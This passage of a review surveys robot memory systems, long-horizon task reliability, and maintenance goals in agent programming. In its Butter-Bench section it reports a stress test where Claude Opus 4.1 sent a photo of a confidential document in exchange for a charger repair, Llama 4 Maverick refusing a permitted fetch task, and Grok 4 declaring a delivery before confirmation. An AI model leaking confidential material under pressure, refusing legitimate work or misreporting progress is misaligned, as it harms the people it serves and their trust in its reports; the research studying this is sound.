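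A scene graph adds relations by linking places and objects in a network. Ginting, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enter the Mind Palace*, group a robot's past viewpoints into areas and link neighbouring ones. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes another link, "contains". If the robot watches someone put an object in a drawer, this link keeps the object on the map after it disappears from view.

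Event records store moments instead of objects. *ReMEmbR* (Anwar, Welsh and colleagues, 2024) writes a caption for every three seconds of video. *RAVEN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) stores an embedding of the image instead of a caption. *Learning to Live* (AgiBot's Yuanzheng Research Team, 2026) keeps selected frames and attaches a much longer record to each.

| Store | Data in one entry |
|---|---|
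| DynaMem, one cube of space | Image features; number of observations; source images; time |
| *Which Objects Stay?*, one object | Position and its uncertainty; appearance embedding; label; probability that the object will still be there at the next visit |
| *Enter the Mind Palace*, one viewpoint in a scene graph | Robot's pose; images; detected objects; captions; link to an area |
| ReMEmbR, one event | Embedding of a caption; position; time |
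| RAVEN, one event | Embedding of an image; pose; time; the image |
| *Learning to Live*, one saved frame | Image; time; pose; why the program saved it; the event; people present; known objects with their holder and owner |

### Where did you last see my keys?

Suppose a robot with RAVEN's memory saw some keys on the hall table at 8:10 and on the kitchen counter at 17:42. When someone asks where the keys are, a vision-language model calls a search tool with a phrase such as "a bunch of keys". The tool embeds the phrase and returns the stored entries with the closest embeddings, each with its image, position and time.

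The hall picture comes first because the keys are easier to see in it. But the person asked about the last sighting, so the best match is the wrong answer. The model has to compare the times, and it can search again by time or position to check whether anyone moved the keys after 17:42. *Learning to Live* makes this easier by returning both the best match and the latest image for each view.

Once the model has enough evidence, it outputs the coordinates stored with the kitchen picture. A route planner finds the shortest path there through the free space on the SLAM map, and the robot sets off.

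Those coordinates usually show where the robot stood when it took the picture, not where the keys were. That is enough for the robot to go back and look, but an arm needs the keys' own position. AgiBot's team tested a program that locates the object using depth data and several views. On 210 questions about long recordings, it cut the average position error from 33 to 25 metres, which is still far too large for an arm to reach the keys.

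A robot also needs a record of ownership to understand the word "my". *CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot assistant that can store a photo of someone's belongings, so that the person can later just say "go pick up mine".

### How often the search works

Anwar and colleagues tested ReMEmbR on 210 questions about seven recordings of a robot driving around a university campus. Robotics experts wrote the questions, which asked what the robot had seen, where and when. A location counted as correct if it was within 15 metres, and a time if it was within two minutes.

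With GPT-4o doing the searching, ReMEmbR correctly answered 72% of questions about stretches under two minutes and 61% of questions about stretches over seven minutes. When it could search only once, its accuracy on the longer stretches fell to 50%. Some questions need several steps, and a first search can return the wrong thing.

Captions are another weak point because they can leave out details. The robot may store "a blue hat with a pink bow" as "a hat", and then no search can recover the bow. Hu and colleagues compared RAVEN, which stores image embeddings, with ReMEmbR, which stores captions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model for both. On 21 questions about real robot recordings, RAVEN answered correctly 92% of the time and ReMEmbR 77%. On 157 questions in simulated buildings, RAVEN answered correctly 80% of the time and ReMEmbR 55%.

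RAVEN and ReMEmbR both did much worse on *FindingDory*, a simulated test in which a robot moves objects around and must later retrace what it did. On ten recordings of about 3,000 frames each, RAVEN succeeded 32% of the time and ReMEmbR 25%.

Better search tools may help as much as better records. AgiBot's researchers had a coding agent write tools for jobs such as counting repeated actions and putting visits in order. The tools raised success from 37.5% to 65.8% on 597 *FindingDory* questions from recordings that the agent had not used, by finding evidence the recordings already contained.

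### Memories of days and months

Ginting and colleagues used recordings made over six months. They built a separate scene graph for each outing, so the robot could compare how a kitchen looked on Tuesday and on Wednesday. The graph for the present started with the rooms but no objects, because any object may have moved. On 150 questions about real and simulated places, this approach scored 65%, compared with 46% for ReMEmbR.

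In one experiment, a legged robot had the records of ten earlier inspections of an office and was asked seven questions that required it to go and look. It made about 3 to 10 fewer room searches than a robot with no memory.

AgiBot's test covered a single day in more detail. Its program processed 24 hours of video from a robot in an office building and saved 1,296 frames. At 12:30, a user asked where his jacket was. The system found a picture from 12:18 of the jacket on a chair in the pantry, and returned it with the robot's position and orientation when it took the picture. Over three attempts at each of six questions, the system scored 29.5 points out of 30. A coding agent with the same language model and the raw video scored 24 and took twelve times as long. The test had only six questions, though, and the program built the memory from the recording afterwards, not while the robot was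 operating.

A robot that runs for weeks also has to throw things away. Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, give each record an expiry time. Raw observations last about 15 minutes by default and summaries of the robot's goals last a day. When a record expires, a language model scores its relevance, and the program extends its life accordingly:

```
new expiry = old expiry + relevance × default lifetime
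```

The model follows a list of rules that it learns from users' complaints. If a user asks about something the robot has forgotten and tells it to remember such things in future, the model changes the list. In tests, this reduced the size of the memory by 45%. Accuracy was poor on the first round of questions, which were deliberately about expired details, but rose by 70% on the second.

### When the keys have moved

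If someone takes the keys from the counter after the robot leaves, the map will still show them there. DynaMem removes a cube once the robot's depth camera detects empty space there, but only within two metres, so entries for other rooms go out of date unnoticed.

A robot that deletes entries quickly can also remove objects that are still there. *Which Objects Stay?* measures both this error and the error of keeping objects that have gone. It estimates how likely each object is to stay put, which should let the robot keep a fridge on the map for months but doubt by the afternoon that a mug is still where it was.

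A robot's failure to see an object also doesn't always mean the object is gone. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) found that, in several conditions, a robot's vision-language model could not distinguish an object that had gone from one it was failing to recognise. When the robot doesn't see a remembered object, the proposed system stops using that memory to direct it, but keeps the memory in case a later sighting confirms it. The robot may therefore give up on keys that are still on the counter.

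CarryOn forces the robot to correct its memory when a place doesn't match it. A checking program rejects the next plan unless it includes a step to update the record. In one example, the robot's memory listed a Rubik's cube on a garage bench. The robot looked there, corrected the entry, then found the cube on the dining table and recorded the new location. For the next request, it went straight to the table.

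The system in *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* (2025) rechecks objects without waiting for a request. Its confidence in the position of movable objects, such as chairs, falls with time, and the lower the confidence, the more the program favours going back to look. Of these memories, this one comes closest to producing a goal, because a drop in confidence is enough to send the robot across the room. Keeping the map current resembles the maintenance goal "keep the sink empty". The designers chose that aim, and each object whose position is in doubt gives the robot a new target.

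### False memories

A memory can also be wrong from the start. When Anwar and colleagues asked a robot in an office to take them to the soda machine, it led them to a water fountain. The captioning model had described the fountain as a "silver machine", and the search relied only on that description.

Such errors can spread. Bärmann and colleagues' system groups observations into events, events into goals, and goals into longer summaries, so one misidentified object can end up in the summary of a whole day. They warn that this is especially likely if the object resembles something a user has told the robot to remember.

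A robot can reach a false conclusion from accurate records. Ginting and colleagues asked their robot to find a desk that nobody had used in recent days, and it chose an occupied one. The desk had been empty each time the robot passed, but the robot's records covered only an hour a day, and it treated the other 23 hours as if it had seen them.

A system that keeps the original images can check them later. In AgiBot's test, a user asked who owned two cups left in a meeting room. The agent looked back through the images, identified the person who had brought the green cup, and reported that the black one had been there before anyone arrived. A coding agent with access to the same memory once said the black cup belonged to someone at the meeting.

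### The week someone was ill

Summaries cause another kind of loss. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) studies it in simulated homes. One resident falls ill for ten days, stays home and leaves things in unusual places, such as a glass on the nightstand. The resident recovers and, in the longer runs, falls ill again. The robot has to find objects by looking in up to three rooms, and nobody tells it about the illness.

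The simplest memory used no language model and listed every room where the robot had seen an object, newest first. Other memories used a language model that wrote notes every night, read the full history of sightings, or did both. The first column of results below covers ten homes over 31 days. The other columns cover three homes over 50 days and show how far accuracy fell on the first day of each illness for objects that had moved to another room.

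| Memory | Right room first | Fall, first illness | Fall, second illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of rooms, no language model | 82% | 59 points | 31 points |
| Sighting history | 85% | 47 points | 25 points |
| Sighting history and notes | 86% | 57 points | 29 points |
| Notes only | 77% | 51 points | 48 points |
| Notes only, with repeated merging and rewriting | 76% | 66 points | 63 points |

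The memories that kept the sightings performed much better in the second illness. When Wang and Srivastava deleted all sightings from the first illness, the list of rooms did as badly in the second illness as in the first. A version of the list that updated only at night didn't improve either, so the speed of updating also mattered. The second-illness figures rest on 4 to 11 questions per home, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

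The notes recorded where objects had gone but not why. Of 426 notes that placed an object in its sick-day location, none mentioned illness. Most contained a time of day or the word "always".

In eight further runs, Wang and Srivastava told the model about the illness the night before it began. The next day, the answers to 47 of 59 questions were in the rooms the model predicted. But in seven of the eight runs, a later nightly update dropped the illness from the notes. In one run, this happened after a single sighting of the resident in the office. The same update recorded the glass being on the nightstand as an ordinary fact about the glass.

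### Reasons, promises and orders

A robot may need to remember the reason for a goal to tell when to drop it, as when Ana called "never mind", and not just to find a glass. If a robot has a note to bring drinks to the bedroom but no record that someone was ill, it has no recorded reason to check when that person recovers.

The entries listed earlier mostly describe what was where, and when. None has a dedicated place for why the robot did something, what it left unfinished, who asked for the task or whether the request still stands. AgiBot's records include a reason, but only for saving the picture.

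Bärmann and colleagues' memory system is a partial exception. It stores summaries of the robot's goals and, in their simulated tests, the conversation too, so it could often answer "why did you do that?" But the summaries are kept for answering questions later and don't serve as instructions to continue a task. They also expire after a day unless the model judges them relevant.

The same system does store one kind of lasting order. If a user tells the robot to always remember where valuable items are, that becomes a rule that affects what it keeps from then on. However, all the rules go in a single list, and Bärmann and colleagues leave the problem of users who disagree to future work. They also warn that the language model may accidentally delete a rule when it edits the list, which would cancel an order that no one had withdrawn.

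Other systems can store almost anything. CarryOn stores facts about users and their belongings. The planner in *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) has a `store_memory` action that takes free text, a scope and a category. It could save "Ana wants the sink kept empty until her guests leave on Sunday", which includes the order, who wants it followed and when it ends.

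So these memories could hold a commitment, though few are designed to. A larger obstacle is that ReMEmbR and RAVEN search their records only when someone asks a question. A note about Ana's sink has no effect until a program looks for it, and people may not ask a question that prompts that search. AgiBot's system can watch for chosen events, such as someone starting a phone call, without being asked, but *Learning to Live* leaves long-term goals to future work.

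### Who else can search the memory?

A robot may record who was in a room even if it keeps no record of who gave it an order. AgiBot's system used a day of office video to name the person who received a cushion at 10:51 and the person who carried it into another room at 11:02. It also reported who reached the desks first, when people returned from lunch, and that a visitor was there at 6:56 a.m. The two people who handled the cushion were members of the project team, but guests in a home would not have volunteered to be recorded.

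Storage limits do not protect residents' privacy, because these records take up little space. The sightings in Wang and Srivastava's simulated homes, which include residents' names, take up less than 75 kilobytes a day, or about 27 megabytes a year. The robot's notes never mentioned illness, but a person reading the sightings could probably work out that someone had stayed home for ten days with a glass by the bed. HomeBody's saved views could reveal where someone keeps their medicine.

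Keeping the memory on the robot helps only partly. Ginting and colleagues stored theirs on the robot but sent the images it retrieved to OpenAI's servers for GPT-4o to examine. These cases are evidence of what someone with access could learn, not of any leak or misuse.

Automatic forgetting isn't designed to protect privacy. Bärmann and colleagues' system keeps what users find useful, so frequent questions about medicine would make it keep more records of medicine. When it forgets something, it leaves a placeholder with the time and the first line of the old summary. The robot can't use that line to answer questions, but the language model still reads it when writing later summaries.

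## How long can these systems run, and how do they fail?

A good memory helps a robot keep track of where it is in a long job, but it doesn't make the individual steps more reliable. Companies often support claims of reliability by reporting how long a robot ran, for example that it made coffee all day. The strength of this evidence depends on what the robot was doing.

The steps in one long task depend on each other. A robot cooking dinner can't serve the soup if it broke the bowls an hour earlier. In repeated work, each job starts from about the same state as the last, so a failure spoils one cup of coffee but doesn't affect the next.

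In Physical Intelligence's best-known endurance run, reported in November 2025, a robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours using π\*0.6, a version of the company's model that had practised on real robots. Each drink takes a few minutes and a short chain of dependent steps, such as grinding the coffee and locking the filter holder into the machine. The robot didn't need to remember earlier drinks to make later ones. The run is good evidence that the hardware holds up and that the policy recovers from common slips, but it is almost no evidence of how the system would handle a job in which later steps depend on work done hours earlier.

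### The Mercedes-Benz trial

More recently, Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz put Apollo 2 humanoids on car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The robots took loose metal brackets from a bin and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. A Gemini Robotics-ER planner tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5, the VLA that Google DeepMind announced that November, moved the arms and hands.

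The trial is a proof of concept, and the company gave no trial count, task duration or line speed, as the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The trial count matters because a success rate based on few attempts is imprecise. If the robots succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 87% to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to about 95% to 97%.

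It also matters whether a "success" means one bracket or a full container. If it means one bracket, the robot gets one in 25 wrong. A container that needs 20 brackets would then be entirely right only 44% of the time, unless someone corrected the mistakes.

The same model's success rate varied much more across laboratory tasks. It closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Its predecessor scored zero on both tasks, so progress has been fast. But a household job that included sweeping would still fail about half the time at that step alone.

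### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a job has 20 steps, each step works 90% of the time, and the job succeeds only if every step does. A robot that can detect a failure and try once more does much better than one that can't:

```
no retry:
    0.90^20                                      = 12%

one retry, robot notices every failure:
    (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.90)^20         = 0.99^20    = 82%

one retry, robot notices 70% of failures:
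    (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.90)^20  = 0.963^20   = 47%
```

In the last case, the first attempt at a step fails 10% of the time. The robot notices 70% of those failures and tries again, and 90% of the second attempts work. This raises the step's success rate by 6.3 percentage points.

More retries barely help if the detector stays the same. With unlimited retries and 70% detection, the job would still succeed only 52% of the time, because the robot never retries failures it doesn't detect. A detection rate of 70% isn't especially pessimistic, since the trained detector in *Guardian* recognised 76% of failed attempts.

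These figures assume that the detector never mistakes a success for a failure and that a failed attempt changes nothing. The second assumption is false when, for example, a robot drops an egg and breaks it.

They also assume that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. If that's wrong, the true success rate could be lower or higher. When a drawer is stuck, the second pull will probably fail as well. If every failed step is one the robot could never do, retrying doesn't help and the success rate stays at 12%. But failures can also cluster in particular homes. If everything works in nine kitchens out of ten and nothing works in the tenth, the average step still succeeds 90% of the time, and so does the whole job.

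### Long household jobs in simulation

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongAct, a simulated household benchmark for planning over long jobs, and its results show this kind of clustering. The benchmark has 300 episodes with an average of nine goals each. One request is to set up a study by putting a laptop and a mug of pens on the desk, bringing coffee and turning on the lamp. A person controlling the simulated robot by keyboard and mouse typically needs more than 500 small movements and actions, and the AI agents often needed more than 2,000.

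The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, left 59% of the objects in the right place and condition but completed only 16% of the tasks in full. People scored 93% and 67%. If the agent had met each of nine goals independently 59% of the time, it would have completed fewer than 1% of the tasks, so its failures must have been concentrated in some episodes. Even so, the gap between 59% and 16% shows that a partial score can greatly overstate how well a system does on jobs that have to be finished.

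In October 2026, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model than GPT-5, which dates from 2025. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, they tested three planners for 450 episodes each on seven simulated household tasks, such as turning off the bedroom lights and bringing a full jug of water to the living room. They varied what the robot remembered at the start and whether objects were missing, hidden or replaced.

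The simplest planner, ReAct, works much like Inner Monologue and writes a short rationale before each choice. In VLM-TAMP, the model proposes subgoals and a conventional planning program works out the actions. Tru-POMDP keeps a weighted list of guesses about the task's goal and where unseen objects might be, and revises it after every action.

| Share of episodes | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
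| Completed the whole task | 45% | 32% | 33% |
| Left out a required action | 20% | 33% | 24% |
| Found an object but never put it where it belonged | 13% | 35% | 30% |
| Put an object in the wrong place | 29% | 27% | 11% |
| Repeated the same action or sequence several times in a row | 2% | 30% | 41% |
| Kept planning or searching when it should have given up | 4% | 0% | 4% |

ReAct did best, although it has the least machinery for handling uncertainty. Muriki and colleagues compared it with versions of VLM-TAMP and Tru-POMDP that they had adapted to their simulator, so the original systems might do better on tasks they were designed for.

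VLM-TAMP never kept going after it should have given up, but it often stopped too soon. Some runs ended when the list of actions ran out, even though parts of the request were undone. The system did not check the whole request after finishing every subgoal. SayCan also tended to stop early, and a newer language model evidently doesn't fix this if the program around it never checks the result against the whole request.

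ReAct had the opposite problem when an object was missing altogether. In some failed runs, it kept going back to places it had already searched. It should have looked in the likely places, reported that the object wasn't there and finished the rest of the job. These planners had no reliable way to detect that a goal was impossible.

### A real robot fetching butter

Simulated tests leave out people, who walk away from their desks and forget to reply. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that included them, run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real settings. The robot was a TurtleBot 4, a wheeled base similar to a robot vacuum cleaner, with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. It had no arms and no VLA, so the test measured only how well a language model could run the robot. The model could drive, take photographs, read a map, dock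 with the charger and exchange messages with people.

The full job was to fetch butter from the kitchen, wait for someone to load it, deliver it, wait for confirmation and return to the charger, all within 15 minutes. Five shorter tasks tested parts of this job. Each of six models had five attempts at each task, and three people did the same tasks by remote control, using the same tools.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of its 30 runs, or 40%, while the people averaged 95%. Four models, including Gemini, each completed the full delivery in two of five runs. No model succeeded in any of its five attempts at one of the shorter tasks, in which the robot had to notice that the person who wanted the butter had moved, then ask where they were or keep looking.

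These models are all more than a year old, and five runs per task are too few to separate models with similar scores. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, reached the kitchen in three of five runs of a navigation task, which Sharrock and colleagues attributed to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the target, even when the line went through walls, and failed attempts sometimes happened to carry the robot around the corner.

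ER 1.5 scored 27% on Butter-Bench. It asked so many unnecessary questions that it failed three of its five full deliveries. This result is consistent with Google DeepMind's finding that ER 1.5 was a much better planner than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Butter-Bench compared it with the larger Pro model, on tasks that depended heavily on dealing with people.

### Which part failed?

A low score doesn't show which part of the system failed. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that even detailed progress scores mix errors of understanding, perception, navigation and movement. The scores also come from an outside evaluator, so they don't show whether the robot detected its own mistake. To find out what went wrong, researchers have to read the records of individual runs, which include failures of every part.

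| Part | What goes wrong | Reported case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | The robot attempts the right step, but the movement fails | Gemini Robotics 2.5 failed a quarter of its attempts to take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 智东西 |
| Success detection | The system treats an unfinished step as finished, or the reverse | Grok 4, an xAI model, docked the robot six seconds after announcing a delivery, before anyone could confirm it | Sharrock and colleagues |
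| Planner | It picks the wrong step or leaves one out | ReAct put a package on a side table instead of the centre table | Muriki and colleagues |
| Memory | A record is missing, false or out of date | ReAct's score for progress and efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.52 when its starting memory was out of date | Muriki and colleagues |
| Loop, stopping early | The program ends the run with work left to do | VLM-TAMP stopped when its list of actions ran out | Muriki and colleagues |
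| Loop, endless retries | The program keeps asking for something that can't work | A robot with a faulty charging dock received the same order to dock more than 20 times | Sharrock and colleagues |
| Loop, losing the original task | The system turns to something else and never comes back | Claude Opus 4.1 got lost while inspecting some packages and never answered the question about them | Sharrock and colleagues |

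Estimates of how common each type of failure is depend heavily on the system and the test. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to label the failures in LongAct, and it attributed 46% to execution, 28% to planning and 26% to perception or memory. But LongAct replaces physical grasping with simulator commands, so "execution" there means choosing and carrying out those commands, and a real arm would add other failures.

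*HELM* (2026) examines OpenVLA, an older open-source policy with no planner, which failed 83 of 200 simulated episodes. Memory problems accounted for 41% of the failures, acting without checking for 33%, and carrying on after an error for 26%. These shares are best read as a rough ranking, because they add up to exactly 100% even though 18% of the failures reportedly had more than one cause.

We can often learn more by removing part of a system than by labelling its failures afterwards. Zhu and colleagues' agent includes a critic, a model that checks each stage of the work and can order a small correction or a new plan. With Qwen3-VL-32B, a smaller open-weight model, the agent completed 15% of tasks in full. Without the critic, it completed 6.5%, and its average number of attempts to handle an object rose from about 29 to 222 per task. It seems to have kept repeating actions that a check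 would have corrected. Removing the agent's record of past events barely changed how much it completed, but it travelled about 30% further because it searched more.

One mistake can also pass through several parts of the system. If a gripper drops a cup, the detector misses the drop and the planner moves on, an engineer could fix the problem by improving either the grip or the detector. Based on the twenty-step arithmetic, it seems better to start with the detector if the robot could recover with a second attempt, and with the grip if it could not.

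### A changed goal or a lost one?

Some of these failures sound as if the robot had adopted a goal of its own. If it had, one would expect it to keep pursuing something nobody had asked for and to work around obstacles, whereas a robot that had merely lost its goal would stop, wander or repeat itself.

When a person told Gemini 2.5 Pro to "pass the butter", it once replied with a joke from *Rick and Morty*, an animated series in which a robot despairs at learning that its purpose is to pass butter. The model wrote that it was "not that robot" and offered to help with something else, but it did not pursue another aim. The phrase probably led the model to continue a familiar scene instead of carrying out the request.

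Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, refused to fetch butter because the robot had no arms, although its instructions explained that people would put things on the tray. Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal allows an agent to drop a goal it believes is impossible. The belief was false in this case, but an agent doesn't need a new goal to drop an old one for that reason.

Claude Opus 4.1 came closer to substituting a target of its own. After turning too far and losing sight of the packages, it wrote that it was lost and would go back to base to get its bearings. Returning to base was a reasonable subgoal of the search, but the model failed to resume searching.

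In the most worrying case, Sharrock and colleagues let the robot's battery run low, made the model believe that the charger was broken, and offered a repair in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture. GPT-5 withheld the picture but gave the laptop's location. It is unclear whether Claude put the robot's power supply above its orders, because in the published exchange a user also asks the robot to go to the desk and describe what is there, so sending the picture carried out a direct request. Sharrock and colleagues suggest that Claude may not have recognised the document as confidential. Repeating the request with a working charger would help to separate these explanations.

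None of these cases shows sustained pursuit of a new goal, but the tests weren't designed to find it. Butter-Bench's longest job lasted 15 minutes, and the researchers cleared the model's context between tasks, so a goal picked up in one task couldn't affect the next. The simulated benchmarks check whether objects end up in the right state, so they could miss an extra goal that didn't involve changing those objects. Muriki and colleagues did record unnecessary actions in 18% to 52% of episodes, depending on the planner, but the ones they describe were searches for things the robot had already located.

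In an early version of Butter-Bench, the charging dock malfunctioned, and Claude Sonnet 3.5, with the battery at 19%, produced pages of mock error messages, a therapy session and a musical about docking. It wrote in one message that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos". Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis as its docking attempts failed.

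The model's first replies had been sensible. After two failed attempts, it reported a timeout and recommended that a person check the dock and move the robot closer. It then kept receiving the same message, "Task: redock". The persistence came from this repeated message, and nothing in the loop could act on the model's advice to stop trying and get help.

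## When does a robot's job end?

Docking has a clear end, but some jobs don't. "Clean the kitchen" is a terminating task because it ends once the kitchen is clean, while "keep the kitchen clean" is a standing instruction that still applies after that.

A robot may make the same movements whether it was told to clean the kitchen once or to keep it clean, so nobody can tell which instruction it received by watching it wipe a counter. The difference appears when someone later leaves a dirty bowl by the sink, because only the instruction to keep the kitchen clean still applies.

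### Goals to reach and goals to keep

Many researchers who program software agents build belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which store their beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, much as Eva does. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) describes the main types of goal that these agents have.

A perform goal asks the agent to carry out a plan, and it succeeds once a plan has run to the end. An achieve goal asks for a state of the world. If the plan finishes and the state still doesn't hold, the agent has to find another plan. A maintain goal asks the agent to keep a condition true. In outline:

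```
achieve( context, success, failure )
    reach a state in which "success" is true
    give up if "failure" becomes true

maintain( context, condition, repair, prevention, success, failure )
    if the condition is false:              adopt the goal "repair"
    if the agent predicts it will be false: adopt the goal "prevention"
    stop if "success" or "failure" becomes true
```

The context is whatever has to be true before the goal applies. Harland and colleagues' main example is a Mars rover that has to keep its battery at 10% or more whenever it is online. If the charge drops below 10%, the rover adopts the goal of charging to 30%, and if it predicts such a drop, it adopts the goal of charging to 60%. They set the success condition for keeping the battery at 10% or more to "false", so that goal can never succeed, and only a battery failure ends it.

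"Clean the kitchen" could be a perform goal or an achieve goal. A robot vacuum that has driven over the whole floor has completed a perform goal, even if there is still cereal under the table. To complete an achieve goal, it would have to check the floor.

In this scheme, a maintenance goal moves the robot only indirectly. The agent monitors the condition and, when necessary, adopts an achieve goal to restore or protect it. "Keep the kitchen clean" becomes a long series of "clean the kitchen" tasks, which very little software can produce.

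### The same orders in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol ◇ means "eventually", or now or at some later moment. The symbol □ means "always", or now and at every later moment.

```
clean the kitchen:                ◇ clean
keep the kitchen clean:           □ ◇ clean
never let the kitchen get dirty:  □ clean
```

The second line means that whenever the kitchen is dirty, it will be clean again later. The third line is closer to the literal meaning of "keep clean", but crumbs from the first slice of toast would violate it. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) makes a similar distinction. It describes maintenance goals in general as properties to preserve over time, then concentrates on goals that the agent restores after each violation.

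The formulas also differ in when anyone can know whether the robot has done its job. If the kitchen is clean at 08:12, the robot has satisfied ◇ clean, even if the kitchen gets dirty later. One dirty bowl violates □ clean for good. But no finite record can show whether the robot has satisfied □ ◇ clean, because a kitchen that has been filthy for a year might be cleaned tomorrow, and a robot that has cleaned every day for a year might never clean again.

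A time limit makes the order more useful:

```
□ ◇≤90 clean
```

This means the kitchen is never more than 90 minutes away from being clean. A person can now detect a breach by checking a clock. The robot still never finishes, though, so it is also hard to say how far along it is. In *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*, Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith define partial completeness for such goals in terms of the goal's relevance.

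### One day in a kitchen

Suppose a household robot has a planner, a VLA and this short program:

```
every hour:
    take a picture of the kitchen
    ask a vision-language model: "Is the kitchen dirty?"
    if yes:
        give the planner the task "Clean the kitchen"
        run the outer loop until the planner reports that it is done
    clear the planner's history and delete the picture
```

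The table covers the kitchen from 07:00 one morning to 07:00 the next. The times are invented, and every cleaning works on the first attempt.

| Mess | Check that finds it | Cleaning ends | Time dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:40, breakfast bowls and crumbs | 08:00 | 08:12 | 32 minutes |
| 12:50, lunch plates | 13:00 | 13:20 | 30 minutes |
| 18:10, pans from dinner | 19:00 | 19:25 | 75 minutes |
| 23:05, a glass by the sink | 00:00 | 00:04 | 59 minutes |

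The other 20 checks find a clean kitchen, so the program does nothing. Over the whole day, the kitchen is clean 86% of the time. If no cleaning takes more than 25 minutes, a mess can last at most 85 minutes: up to an hour until the next check and 25 minutes for the cleaning. The system therefore satisfies the 90-minute version of "keep the kitchen clean".

Yet at 03:00, no learned component has a goal. The vision-language model processed one picture and a question about it each hour from midnight to 03:00, and it keeps nothing between runs. The planner's history is empty. The VLA's parameters haven't changed since before breakfast. Only the hourly program connects one cleaning with the next, and it doesn't contain the words "keep the kitchen clean".

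An engineer could replace the planner with a different company's model overnight, and the robot would still put the breakfast dishes in the dishwasher. If the engineer deleted the hourly program instead, the robot would never clean again, and neither the planner nor the VLA would do anything to restore the program.

By Cohen and Levesque's definition, the system has at most four persistent goals during the day, each lasting as long as one cleaning. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) uses a thermostat as its example of a maintenance goal, and this kitchen program works the same way, except that it controls a robot that can do much more than a heater.

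The program can also look determined. If a burnt-on stain won't come off, the kitchen will fail every check, and the robot will scrub the same stain 24 times a day. Each attempt starts from scratch because the program has cleared the record of the last one. In Harland and colleagues' terms, the goal has no failure condition. A designer could add one by having the program count failed cleanings and message the owner after the third.

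BDI programmers have a related problem. According to Bordini and Hübner (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, they typically write reactive behaviour as rules that belong to no particular goal. The hourly kitchen check is such a rule, since nothing in it records what the cleaning is for. Bordini and Hübner instead place such rules inside a plan for a goal. If the kitchen check belonged to a plan for hosting guests, the agent could presumably stop applying it once it no longer had that goal.

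### Preventing the mess

Suppose the designer changes the program so that every hour it gives the planner the words "keep the kitchen clean", a picture and the family calendar, and asks what the robot should do now. The calendar shows dinner for eight at 19:00. At 16:00 the kitchen is spotless, so the first program would have done nothing. Under the new program, the planner has the robot empty the dishwasher to make room for the plates, then sends it to charge. It also asks Ana whether the guests will be cooking.

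Agent programmers call the first design reactive maintenance, because the robot acts after a breach, and the second proactive maintenance, because it acts before one. In the first design, the planner never received the standing instruction, only "clean the kitchen" four times a day. In the second, the designer didn't write a rule about dishwashers, so the planner had to work out from the standing instruction what could go wrong and what to do about it.

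This requires prediction, which used to be a serious obstacle. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* noted in 2012 that almost all BDI platforms supported only reactive maintenance. A current language model can easily guess that dinner for eight will leave a lot of dirty plates.

Even the second design doesn't need a learned component that keeps a goal overnight, because the program repeats the instruction every hour. But some of the robot's preparations now take more than an hour to become useful. If the planner at 17:00 has no record of why the robot is charging, it may send the robot to water the plants. A sensible designer would save the plan between calls. The system would then keep a target and steps toward it even during hours when the kitchen was clean, which is much closer to a persistent goal than the hourly check is.

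### What does prediction save?

In *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of maintenance in a simulated Mars rover. The rover had to visit up to 15 random cells in a 20-by-20 grid, and each move used one unit of battery. Its battery held 40 units, and it could recharge only at a depot in the centre.

The reactive rover had to consider recharging whenever its battery fell to 20 units. That is about the number of moves from the farthest corner to the depot, so the rule was safe everywhere but wasteful near the depot. The proactive rover needed only enough charge to get back from where it was, such as three units when it was three moves away.

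All the rovers visited all their cells. With the same kind of scheduler, the proactive rovers used less battery than the reactive ones, so prediction saves resources. Choosing a better order of jobs can save more. A reactive rover whose scheduler simulated many possible orders of actions before choosing one used less battery than a proactive rover with the older scheduler.

### Information, resources and other people

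A robot that prevents breaches has reasons to do things nobody asked for, such as gathering information to improve its predictions. It can use the family's calendar to prepare for dinner, but if it also had their messages, it could prepare for guests nobody had put on the calendar.

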